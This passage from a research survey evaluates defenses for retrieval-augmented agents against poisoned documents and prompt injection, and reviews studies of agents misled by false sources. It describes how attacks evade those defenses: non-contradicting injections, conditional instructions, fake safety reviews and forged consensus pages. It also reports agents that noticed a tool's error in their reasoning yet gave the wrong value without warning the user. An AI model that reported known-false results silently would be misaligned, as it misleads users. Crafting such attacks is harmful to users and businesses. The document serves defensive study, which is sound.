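The threshold also protects less when few passages answer the question. With five answers or fewer, a fifth of the total is at most one, so every keyword passes, including one that appears only on the malicious page. This may happen often. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that on average only 26 percent of the documents retrieved for questions in RealtimeQA, a common test set, contained the correct answer word for word. An agent that retrieves ten documents may therefore have only two or three useful ones.

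### Certifying an answer

In the station example, the final prompt lists either Central alone or Central and Harbor, whatever the malicious page contains. If the model answers correctly in both cases, the attacker can't make it fail.

Xiang and colleagues call such a result a certificate. It proves that the system will answer a particular question correctly no matter what an attacker writes in up to k' malicious passages. The software that computes it starts with the honest passages and works out which keywords will always survive, which can't reach the threshold even with k' extra votes, and which the attacker can add or leave out. It then runs the model on every possible list of surviving keywords and records the worst answer. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many lists to check, and the software records no guarantee.

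For multiple-choice questions, a plain vote is enough, and the certificate is simpler. The leading answer is safe if it beats the runner-up by more than k' votes among the honest passages.

Computing a certificate requires knowing which passages are honest and what the correct answer is. Researchers have this information in a test, but an agent in deployment doesn't. Certified accuracy therefore measures how a system performs on a set of test questions, and users can't rely on it to tell whether a particular answer is safe.

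Xiang and colleagues also state that no method can work unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person who relied only on the passages couldn't identify the right answer. This is the same limit of one-half that applies to meters, except that honest passages that don't address the question don't count toward the majority. When five of the ten passages were malicious, RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero.

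### Combining longer answers

A list of keywords is a poor basis for a paragraph, so RobustRAG uses another method for longer text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each candidate and choosing among them. RobustRAG runs the model separately on each passage, adds up each candidate's probabilities across the runs and picks the token with the highest total. Every run then continues from the same partial answer. Since no probability can exceed 1, one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

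For short answers, the certificate requires the leading token to be ahead by more than k' at every step, counting only the honest passages. If their totals are 5.2 for the leading token and 1.1 for the runner-up, the lead is 4.1, and one malicious passage can't reverse it.

A lead that large is unlikely at every step of a biography. When the lead is small, RobustRAG therefore uses the token that the model would have chosen with no passages, which the attacker can't influence. At some steps the attacker can determine which of the two tokens the system uses, so the number of possible biographies grows with each such step. When there were too many to grade, Xiang and colleagues sometimes graded a random sample of 100. Those scores are estimates rather than strict guarantees, because a sample can miss the worst case.

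### RobustRAG's results

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search, one of them malicious. On RealtimeQA without an attack, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 71 percent of questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy was 38 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, certified accuracy was 69 to 71 percent, so combining free text accounts for much of the difficulty.

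RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. Prompt injection often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against ordinary RAG, and RobustRAG reduced this to roughly 10 percent. For Llama-2-7B on RealtimeQA, keyword counting cut the attack success rate from 97 to 12 percent and raised accuracy under attack from 1 to 64 percent. The scoring was lenient, because a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, even next to a wrong one.

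Larger groups can improve accuracy but weaken security. With three passages in each group, the model has more information for each answer, and Mistral-7B recovered the 7 points of accuracy on RealtimeQA that it had lost from combining token probabilities. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one malicious passage can corrupt a quarter of the answers. Putting all ten in one group is the same as ordinary RAG.

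RobustRAG did less well in a later test, *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which attacked it with false documents optimized to survive the filtering and paraphrasing steps of a real RAG system. With RobustRAG, the model endorsed the false claim 14.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 27.5 percent without a defense. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the rate was still 44 percent. One possible reason is that few of the retrieved documents address any given claim, so too few are left to outvote the false one.

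Attack success rates also leave out some of the harm a defense can do. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoned documents, and with and without a defense. They found that defenses can prevent some attacks but can also introduce the attacker's answer where it would not have appeared without the defense. Changing the criterion for success changed which defense ranked best.

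### Searching for documents that agree

RobustRAG's keyword method did poorly on biographies because the final prompt contained so little of the original text. Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG instead uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust, then gives the model the full text of those documents. To choose them, it finds the largest consistent set of answers, as Irving's search does for meter readings.

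The model first answers the question from each document alone, and software drops any document that produces "I don't know". A language-inference model, which is a smaller model trained to classify whether one statement supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, then compares every pair of answers. The software represents each document as a point in a graph and connects two points if the probability that their answers contradict each other is at least 50 percent. It then chooses the largest group of points with no connections among them, called the maximum independent set. In a tie, it chooses the group with the higher-ranked search results.

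In the station example, the five documents that say Central form the largest group. The attacker no longer gains anything by supporting the outdated page, because that makes only two documents that say Harbor. But if only one honest document had named a station, it would have tied with the malicious one, and search rank alone would have decided the answer.

Shen and colleagues note that finding the maximum independent set is NP-hard. This matters little for an agent, because 20 documents can form about one million groups, and an ordinary computer can check them all in milliseconds.

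### The guarantees and their assumptions

ReliabilityRAG has two guarantees. If the contradiction judge makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of honest documents. If the judge is imperfect and at most one-fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance that a malicious document enters the consistent set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. Both guarantees assume that the honest documents are relevant and agree with one another.

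The proof for an imperfect judge covers two types of error. A false contradiction between two honest documents can reduce the size of the honest group by at most one. A missed contradiction is more dangerous, but a malicious document can join a large honest group only if the judge misses its contradiction with every member. If the judge misses a fifth of contradictions at random, a malicious document has about one chance in 3,000 of joining a given group of five.

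That calculation assumes, as the proof does, that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because honest answers to a factual question are often nearly identical. If an attacker finds wording that the judge doesn't recognize as contradicting one answer of "Central", the judge is likely to miss the contradiction with the other four as well. The chance of the attacker's answer joining the group would then be closer to one in five. Engineers have the same problem with meters that share a transformer.

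The theorem also sets a strict limit on false contradictions. With 40 honest documents and ten malicious ones, the judge can miss about a quarter of the real contradictions but must report false ones in fewer than about 1 in 160 pairs of honest documents. The judge that Shen and colleagues used is 91 percent accurate on an ordinary language-inference benchmark and 70 percent accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These figures cover all types of error, so they can't be compared directly with the limit on false contradictions, but they don't suggest that the judge meets it.

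Shen and colleagues therefore also simulated smaller sets, with a judge that reported a false contradiction in 5 percent of honest pairs and missed 20 or 40 percent of real contradictions. Malicious documents rarely entered the largest set until about three of 10 documents, or seven of 20, were malicious. The simulation treated the judge's errors as independent.

### ReliabilityRAG's results

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained an instruction to give a wrong answer. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 given by another model.

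| Task and attack | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no attack | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| RealtimeQA, top result malicious | 49 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA, last result malicious | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, top result malicious | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, last result malicious | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

The two defenses performed similarly on short answers under attack, but ReliabilityRAG did much better on biographies. It was also more accurate when several documents were malicious. With four malicious documents out of ten, its accuracy on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B was about 52 percent, compared with 26 percent for RobustRAG. For that test, Shen and colleagues replaced documents that lacked the answer with paraphrases of ones that had it. Every benign document therefore contained the answer, which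 is rarely true of real search results.

With 50 documents, ReliabilityRAG takes random samples instead of reading each document alone. In the tests, it drew 20 pairs of documents, favoring those with a higher search rank, and looked for the largest consistent set among the 20 resulting answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that if malicious documents have a tenth of the total weight, there is about a 98 percent chance that most of the pairs will contain none of them.

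The top result starts with about a tenth of the weight in this scheme, but in tests where it was malicious, it ended up in the trusted set for 61 percent of the questions. That fell to 12 percent when the malicious result ranked 25th and 1 percent when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues explain that a malicious document at the top gains weight when the software drops irrelevant ones.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should trust search rank at all. Xiang and colleagues refused to use it because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues consider it hard to manipulate, since search engines have fought such attempts for over two decades. Shen and colleagues' argument is reasonable for popular web searches, but an agent reading an inbox has no comparable ranking.

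### A judge in place of a residual

The contradiction judge serves the same purpose as residuals on a power grid, but there is no known measurement model H to predict what a page should contain. ReliabilityRAG therefore uses another model to judge whether two answers conflict. An engineer can set the false-alarm rate of a residual test in advance. The judge's output is usually close to 0 or 1, but it has no established false-alarm rate for the pages an agent might retrieve.

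The judge also reads text the attacker has influenced. An attacker who wants to hide a false meter reading usually has to falsify several other meters too, but one well-written document might be enough to fool a language model, however many uncorrupted ones it also reads.

Comparing answers only in pairs can also miss contradictions. In the four-meter example, any two readings are consistent with each other even if one is false, so the software can detect a fault only by comparing three or more at once. The same can happen with text. One page might list a room at $140 a night, another might give the length of the booking as three nights, and a third might give the total as $280. Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three can't be.

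Shen and colleagues tested how much the system depends on the judge by randomly reversing its verdicts. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and ten documents, accuracy under attack was 65 to 67 percent when they reversed a tenth of the verdicts and 51 to 55 percent when they reversed half. Ordinary RAG scored 49 percent with a malicious top result and 12 percent with a malicious last result. Shen and colleagues conclude that the defense's performance declines gradually as the judge makes more errors.

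But reversing half the verdicts at random makes each one as likely to be wrong as right, so they give no information about which answers conflict. The remaining protection must come from something else, perhaps dropping irrelevant documents, preferring high-ranked ones or giving the model fewer documents to read. Some of ReliabilityRAG's measured advantage over ordinary RAG may therefore not come from cross-checking.

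### Malicious answers that contradict nothing

ReliabilityRAG can exclude a malicious document only if the answer generated from it contradicts the answers from honest documents. Shen and colleagues argue that it will, because the attacker wants an output that honest documents wouldn't produce. Their argument is convincing for a question with one right answer. For example, an attacker who wants the agent to believe that the nearest station is Airport has to contradict the honest documents, in which it is Central.

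The argument is weaker when an answer can include several things. Suppose a user asks for some good hotels near a station, and an attacker wants to add one to the list. The malicious page recommends a hotel that no honest page mentions, which doesn't contradict any of them. The judge would probably classify the answers as unrelated, and the software connects only answers that contradict each other. The injection that Gong and colleagues used to add an organizer's private phone number to a workshop announcement also changes the output without contradicting any honest document.

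Shen and colleagues tried one attack of this kind. If the correct answer is A and the attacker's is B, the injected text tells the model to answer "A or B", which the judge rarely considers a contradiction of A. When the top result of 50 documents was malicious, it entered the trusted set for 72 percent of questions, up from 61 percent. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose A when other documents supported it. An attacker who only wants to add something to the answer wouldn't have to offer the model that choice to avoid contradicting A.

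A document can also pass the check if it affects the model differently when read alone. Shen and colleagues describe a page with an instruction to output one answer if it is the only document and another if it isn't. The model gives the correct answer when it reads the page in isolation, so the page joins the trusted set. The model then reads it with the other trusted documents, and the page can influence the final answer. Shen and colleagues consider this attack less practical but acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover it. RobustRAG's keyword method avoids the problem because the model never reads the passages again.

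### Finding the center of the passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so software can measure how close two passages are in meaning without asking a model for separate answers or looking for contradictions.

In the main tests, PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the three embeddings in each group into one longer vector, so that each group is a point in space. It then finds the smallest ball that is centered on one of these points and contains more than half of them, and selects the group at the center. It averages the embeddings in that group, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and gives the model this average in place of the text. The approach resembles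 least median of squares, which for a single quantity picks the middle of the shortest interval that contains half the readings.

The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of poisoned passages. With one poisoned passage out of eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer applies. Grouping makes the method less robust than a vote among the eight individual passages, which could tolerate three false ones.

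Unlike RobustRAG, PRA-RAG certifies a limit on the angle by which an attacker can move the combined embedding. In tests with attacks, the average limit ranged from about 50 to 130 degrees, depending on the model and the attack. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit that large can't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

The measured results are better than the limits suggest. The table shows the percentages of correct answers and successful attacks for Mistral-7B when Tan and colleagues poisoned 20 percent of the retrieved passages. Natural Questions contains ordinary search queries, while many questions in HotpotQA require facts from more than one article.

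| Defense | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, attack succeeded | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 46 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG | 66 | 9 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 62 | 1 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers. With another model, Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG did better on both measures on a third test set. It answered 68 percent of questions correctly and 1 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 40 and 7 percent for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 26. With GPT-5-mini, a more recent model, attack success rates were between 0 and 9 percent.

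Embeddings are better at detecting a passage that is unlike the others than one that differs in a single important detail. Two hotel listings that differ only in price, $90 in one and $140 in the other, would probably have very similar embeddings, even though the price determines which hotel the agent books. Tan and colleagues also say that PRA-RAG is meant mainly for poisoned text and not for prompt injection.

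### Questions that need several documents

Isolated reading assumes that each document, or small group of documents, contains enough information to answer the question. Suppose a user asks which of two hotels is closer to a conference. An invitation gives the venue, and each hotel's address is on its own website. A model that reads any one of these documents alone can only say "I don't know", even though together they contain the answer.

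Larger groups help only if the right documents happen to be in the same group, and they also give each malicious document more influence. PRA-RAG reads three passages at a time, but across six models it still answered only 29 to 51 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, even without an attack.

Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. The agent would first ask where the conference is, then look up each hotel's address. Each of those questions needs its own majority of honest sources, and ten documents might include only one that gives the venue. A false answer about the venue would make the later comparison meaningless even if both hotel addresses were correct.

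Some tasks are hard to divide in this way. A summary of a long email exchange depends on which messages reply to which, and a legal contract may define a term on one page and use it on another. A model that read each part separately would lack context it needs to interpret that part correctly.

### Answers and actions

All the tests above measure the quality of text. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a newer system that also looks for geometric consensus, uses the same kind of test, with 100 questions from each of three question-answering datasets. None of these experiments measures whether an agent sent an email to the wrong person or bought something the user didn't want.

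Isolated reading can prevent some unwanted actions. If the model that reads each page has no tools, as in the dual-model pattern, a planted command can only produce a strange answer, which the software will usually discard when it combines the results. But this protection comes from withholding the tools, so it works even if the agent reads only one page.

Voting on the action itself is harder. Five websites can each list the price of a room, but whether the agent should book it depends on the user's budget and on the other hotel. When an agent handles an inbox, each honest email may call for a different response, so disagreement among the proposed actions wouldn't indicate an attack. Many actions also change what the agent reads next, but RobustRAG's certificate covers only a single question with a fixed set of passages.

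Isolated reading fits more easily into a system like CaMeL. The program for the hotel booking could collect several separate readings of each price and combine them before choosing a room, so an attacker would need enough false listings to change a combined price. If the task required the agent to choose its next step based on what it had read, the program would also need a rule for deciding when the sources agreed well enough to act.

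## What agents do when one source is false

An agent that doesn't use isolated reading relies on its model to detect when two pages disagree and to choose between them. In 2026, several research groups tested how well models do this by planting misleading material and checking whether it ended up in the agent's answer.

### One false article among thousands

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests agents in four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and people in these worlds don't exist, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory. Shah and Ozgur discarded questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. Agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. They were tested with ordinary search results and again with a single false article at the top of the first search, while all the truthful articles remained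 available.

One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist and describes $2.5 million as an outdated figure from an early draft. With one vote per article, the correct figure would win by at least four votes to one.

| | Correct answers, no false article | Correct answers, one false article |
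|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The human figures come from only 50 questions in one world. The participants also had an advantage because their instructions warned them that some articles might be plausible but false, and they saw each question in both versions. Shah and Ozgur therefore treat the human result only as evidence that the questions are answerable.

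The agents' prompt contained a milder warning that articles might include fabrications, and instructions to be skeptical and cross-reference sources when possible. But the agents hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with it and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high as their accuracy collapsed. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

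### Newer models

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025. Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRNOISE*, tested newer models on 100 tasks where the true answer takes some work to find. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the correct answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The false document is a short trade review that directly names a different supplier.

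| Model | Correct answers, no false document | Correct answers, one false document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1. It retrieved at least one true record in every run, but it collected a complete set in only 16 of 100 runs, down from 45. When Nie and colleagues gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. GPT-5.4 can usually resolve the conflict if it has the evidence, but it often stops looking once it has found a direct answer. Stopping early doesn't explain every error, because in some runs it had already retrieved records that refuted the false answer.

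A single record may not conflict with the trade review, so the agent has to work out what several records imply together. State estimation software does this every time, but an agent does it only if the model takes that step. When Nie and colleagues replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false document present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100.

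Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in agents that write long research reports. They tested six combinations of agent software and language model on 100 tasks. Without planted documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion the researchers had chosen for the task, but 54.7 percent did when one document was planted. The underlying models could recognize the documents as false when asked to check them. The researchers had kept only documents that five models, including the three used in the agents, had all classified as misleading in such a check.

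Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust the top search result too much, but they didn't test other positions. Zhu and colleagues tested different positions with several planted documents at a time and found almost no difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2 percent of reports when the documents were at the top of the results and 64.5 percent when they were at the bottom. Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5 percent when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5 percent when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, too late for further searches to displace it.

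### When every search result is wrong

In those experiments, the truth was within reach. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested agents whose tools returned plausible but wrong information. They used 14 models and three tools:

- A web search, for answering factual questions. Software rewrote the relevant parts of the results to support one wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and removed the right answer.
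- A sub-agent, which is a second language model that the agent can delegate work to. It supplied document summaries, each with one false claim. One summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- A code executor, for arithmetic. Software multiplied every number in its output by a wrong factor.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer contained the false information it had received. The override rate covers only the questions the model could answer correctly without the tool.

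| Tool | Average adoption rate | Average override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The altered search results are like a power grid's meter readings after a hidden shift. They agree with one another, so comparing them does not reveal the alteration, and only the model's own knowledge can contradict them. This makes the search figures hard to compare with Shah and Ozgur's, where the agent ignored an honest majority. It is reasonable for agents to accept some of these results, because people give them search tools partly to make up for a model's out-of-date memory, and an agent that rejected every surprising result would be of little use.

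The override rate is better evidence of a problem, especially for facts that can't change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Agents also adopted 12.6 percent of nonsensical answers, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

The arithmetic errors were easier to expose, because an agent could have asked the tool for a sum it already knew, such as 2 + 2, much as an engineer might test a suspect meter on a known voltage. Repeating the same calculation would not have helped, since the wrong factor stayed the same throughout a problem. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6 percent of the problems without the tool, yet it adopted the tool's wrong value on 60.2 percent of the problems it could solve.

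Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the 14-model averages, but with so few questions the differences among the four models mean little.

### Noticing the error and reporting it anyway

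Agents often made more tool calls when a tool's output was wrong, especially with the code executor, so they may have suspected a problem. Yang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this in the reasoning of two Qwen3 models, which make their full reasoning available. In the arithmetic runs where these models reported the wrong value, 88 to 96 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned some conflict or oddity in the output. The correct value appeared in 64 to 73 percent of them, so the models had often worked out the right answer but reported the tool's answer instead.

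The agents rarely warned the user about false information. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated false information included a warning, and one model, Muse Glimmer, accounted for most of those. This is like power grid software that detects a bad reading but keeps it in the estimate without alerting anyone.

The models seem to defer to the code executor in particular. In a test of six models, they adopted 40.2 percent of wrong values when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8 percent when the same output appeared in the user's message. The agents also had no tool to call in the second case, which may explain part of the gap. For search results, the way the text arrived made little difference.

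*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports more encouraging behavior from a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The model had to look up the color code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis. When its only evidence was an unsupported record, it repeated the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials if the record came from a tool and in all 60 if it was plain text. In a separate run where it also had a reliable tool for checking the code, it used the tool in all 144 trials and always gave the right answer. The task was artificial and the prompt invited the model to check, but the result suggests that Opus 5 will verify a claim when there is an obvious way to do so.

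### True evidence about a different question

A source can also mislead an agent without containing anything false. Suppose a user asks which film officially won Best Picture in a year when the presenters first announced the wrong one. A document that says which film they first announced is accurate but answers a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give that name to cases where an agent uses such an answer without checking that it fits the question.

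Researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and wrote similar questions with different answers. They then added documents to the agents' search results that truthfully answered the similar questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three models and the four benchmarks. The largest drop was on the XBench benchmark, where the accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch, a model designed for search, fell from 69.3 to 52.0 percent. It gave the similar question's answer to about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly without the added documents.

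The effect varied by model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on XBench, perhaps because it opened an added document in just 2 of 100 runs, while Tongyi DeepResearch did so in 74. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 52.3 percent, because a fact about a neighboring question can be a useful clue.

The grid equivalent is the meter that an installer connected backward, where the error is in H and not in the reading. Checking whether the document is true doesn't help, because it is true. For example, a hotel page that lists a room at $90 may be accurate for a different weekend. An agent that compares it with four pages listing the right weekend at $140 will see the disagreement, but it may conclude that the $90 page is false when it has actually misread the page.

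Zhang and colleagues also varied the added documents for Tongyi DeepResearch. Its accuracy was 49.5 percent when ten documents supported the same neighboring answer and 73.0 percent when they supported several different ones. Misleading sources did less damage when they disagreed with each other, just as errors in meters do less damage when they are unrelated.

### Planted safety warnings

An attacker can exploit an agent's caution as well as its trust. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend travel services such as taxi drivers, surf schools and jeep tours. They gave each model a page of reviews, a quarter of them fake. The fake reviews described a serious hazard at the legitimate companies, such as a tour operator abandoning a family during a medical emergency, and recommended a fictitious competitor, LocalGems.

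When the page had fake reviews, the models recommended LocalGems as their main or only choice in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent without them. The rate was slightly higher with ordinary instruction injections, at 66.0 percent, but those are easier to catch. Lakera Guard, a commercial injection detector, let through 78 percent of the fake warnings and only 16 percent of the injections. The warnings contain no command to the model, so they look like any other review.

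The attack depended on the hazard. Fake reviews that accused the companies of unethical conduct succeeded only 8.2 percent of the time, about the same as reviews that just praised LocalGems. The attacker also didn't need many fake reviews. In a smaller test with two models, four fake warnings on a page of 120 reviews worked 74 percent of the time.

Honest reviewers outnumbered the attacker 29 to 1 on that page, but their reviews didn't clearly contradict the warnings. A customer who enjoyed a jeep tour in May can't know whether the company abandoned someone in June. The agent therefore sees no obvious residual, only a serious claim that the other reviews don't mention. The attack works because it is often sensible to take such a claim seriously.

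### What instructions to verify achieve

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to check. The table shows how often agents adopted the misleading answer, or chose the attacker's company, before and after researchers added such an instruction.

| Study | What misled the agent | Added instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | A false summary, with true records available | Make sure the documents support the answer | 84.0% | 69.1% |
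| Nie and colleagues | The same | Check any summary against individual records | 84.0% | 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Search results altered to support a wrong answer | Verify conflicting results with more tool use | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong output from a code executor | The same | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | True evidence about a neighboring question | State exactly what each piece of evidence supports | 20.7% | 14.3% |
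| Zendel and colleagues | Fake safety warnings | Require independent corroboration | 68.4% | 3.6% |

General advice to verify helped only a little. Nie and colleagues had more success when they warned the agent that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to trust the underlying records instead. This nearly describes the attack in advance, so they regard it as a test of what GPT-5.4 can do, not as a realistic defense. The result confirms that the model could find and use the records.

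Verification also requires access to accurate information. In Yang and colleagues' search test, every further search returned altered results too, so it's not surprising that the instruction lowered adoption by only about five points. Telling models to compare the results with their own knowledge worked slightly better, reducing adoption to 67.6 percent, but it also lowered their accuracy with correct search results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Labeling the altered results as low-reliability had a similarly small effect, reducing adoption to 70.3 percent.

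Checking a finished report has the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check each claim in one system's reports against the same pool of documents the first agent had. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion fell from 60–76 percent to 20–58 percent, depending on the model. For one model, combining this check with an instruction to verify worked less well than either alone, perhaps because the second agent found the false documents again and relied on them.

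Zendel and colleagues' corroboration rule was much more effective. It requires the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts are very similar in wording, timing or story. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but can't rule out a company because of it until sources outside that group of similar accounts confirm it. In effect, the rule counts a cluster of similar reviews as one source.

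| Model | Attack succeeded without the rule | Attack succeeded with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 1.3% |

The models still mentioned the hazard in 98.4 percent of their answers, but they ruled out a legitimate company because of it in only 4.0 percent, down from 90.9 percent.

Several features of the test probably helped. All the reviews were already on one page, so the agent didn't have to search for other opinions, and the fake ones were alike enough to recognize as a group. The rule also names the exact type of claim the attacker used. Zendel and colleagues didn't test it against their other fake reviews, which invented official endorsements or praised LocalGems in detail. Without the rule, those reviews worked better than safety warnings on four of the six models tested.

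The rule also has a drawback, which Zendel and colleagues acknowledge but did not measure. When only one person has reported a real danger, an agent that follows the rule will keep recommending the company until someone else confirms the report.

As with the other instructions in the table, the model has to apply the rule itself, and it can misjudge which reviews are independent or fail to follow the rule at all.

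Zendel and colleagues also caution that they tested only an attacker who doesn't know about the rule. An attacker who knows about it could fake corroboration by spreading the warning across more accounts and websites in more varied wording. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, have already built test pages that surround a false claim with ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback that appear to confirm it.

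## False agreement among sources

An attacker who spreads a false claim across many websites is using a form of Sybil attack, in which one party appears under many identities to gain the influence of a crowd. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) relates the problem to information cascades, in which people follow earlier decisions and so agree without adding independent evidence. A cascade can happen without an attacker, as when ten websites repeat the same mistaken press release.

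Majority voting, RobustRAG's keyword counts and the search for the largest consistent set all give each source one vote, so false agreement of either kind can defeat them.

### The cost of one more false source

To falsify another meter, an attacker on a power grid usually has to break into another device or communication channel. The number of meters is also fixed, so each one the attacker takes over leaves one fewer uncorrupted reading. Engineers can install more meters to make a majority harder to capture.

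An attacker can create a false majority on the web without changing any honest source. If five honest sites list a hotel room at $140 and the attacker adds six pages that list it at $90, an agent that follows the majority will accept $90. The sixth page takes little more work to produce than the first. Reading more pages doesn't help if the attacker can keep adding them.

The attacker's pages have to appear in the search results, which takes some effort. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is getting easier because of generative engine optimization, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will find and use them. The defender has to check where the sources came from for every query, while the attacker needs only a few pages that are easy to make.

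The ease of publishing web pages weakens any bound on the number of corrupted sources. Assuming that at most two of ten meters are false is a claim about how hard it is to corrupt a third, but the same assumption about web pages is a guess about how many the attacker has published. A bound on the number of corrupted institutions is easier to defend. Chen and colleagues assume that their attacker can publish pages freely but can't take over established government or university sites. An agent that required several such institutions to agree would force the attacker to break into existing sites instead of publishing new pages.

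### Manufactured agreement in search results

Chen and colleagues' test, SearchGEO, measures how often manufactured pages lead an agent to recommend the brand an attacker wants. It has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with a target brand. The agent receives real Google results, but in the attacks, software replaces the first result or the first three with manufactured pages. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on 308 cases each, asking every question once without an attack and six times with different attacks.

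Attack success ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden text and misleading search summaries rarely worked, with averages between 0.3 and 2.4 percent. Three other attacks, which made the sources look more credible, did much better:

- Forged authority: one page imitates the website of an institution.
- Apparent agreement: three pages, written to look like an institution's site, a news report and a forum post, support the brand without mentioning each other.
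- Citation chain: a review cites an authoritative-looking page, and a forum post cites both.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
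| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
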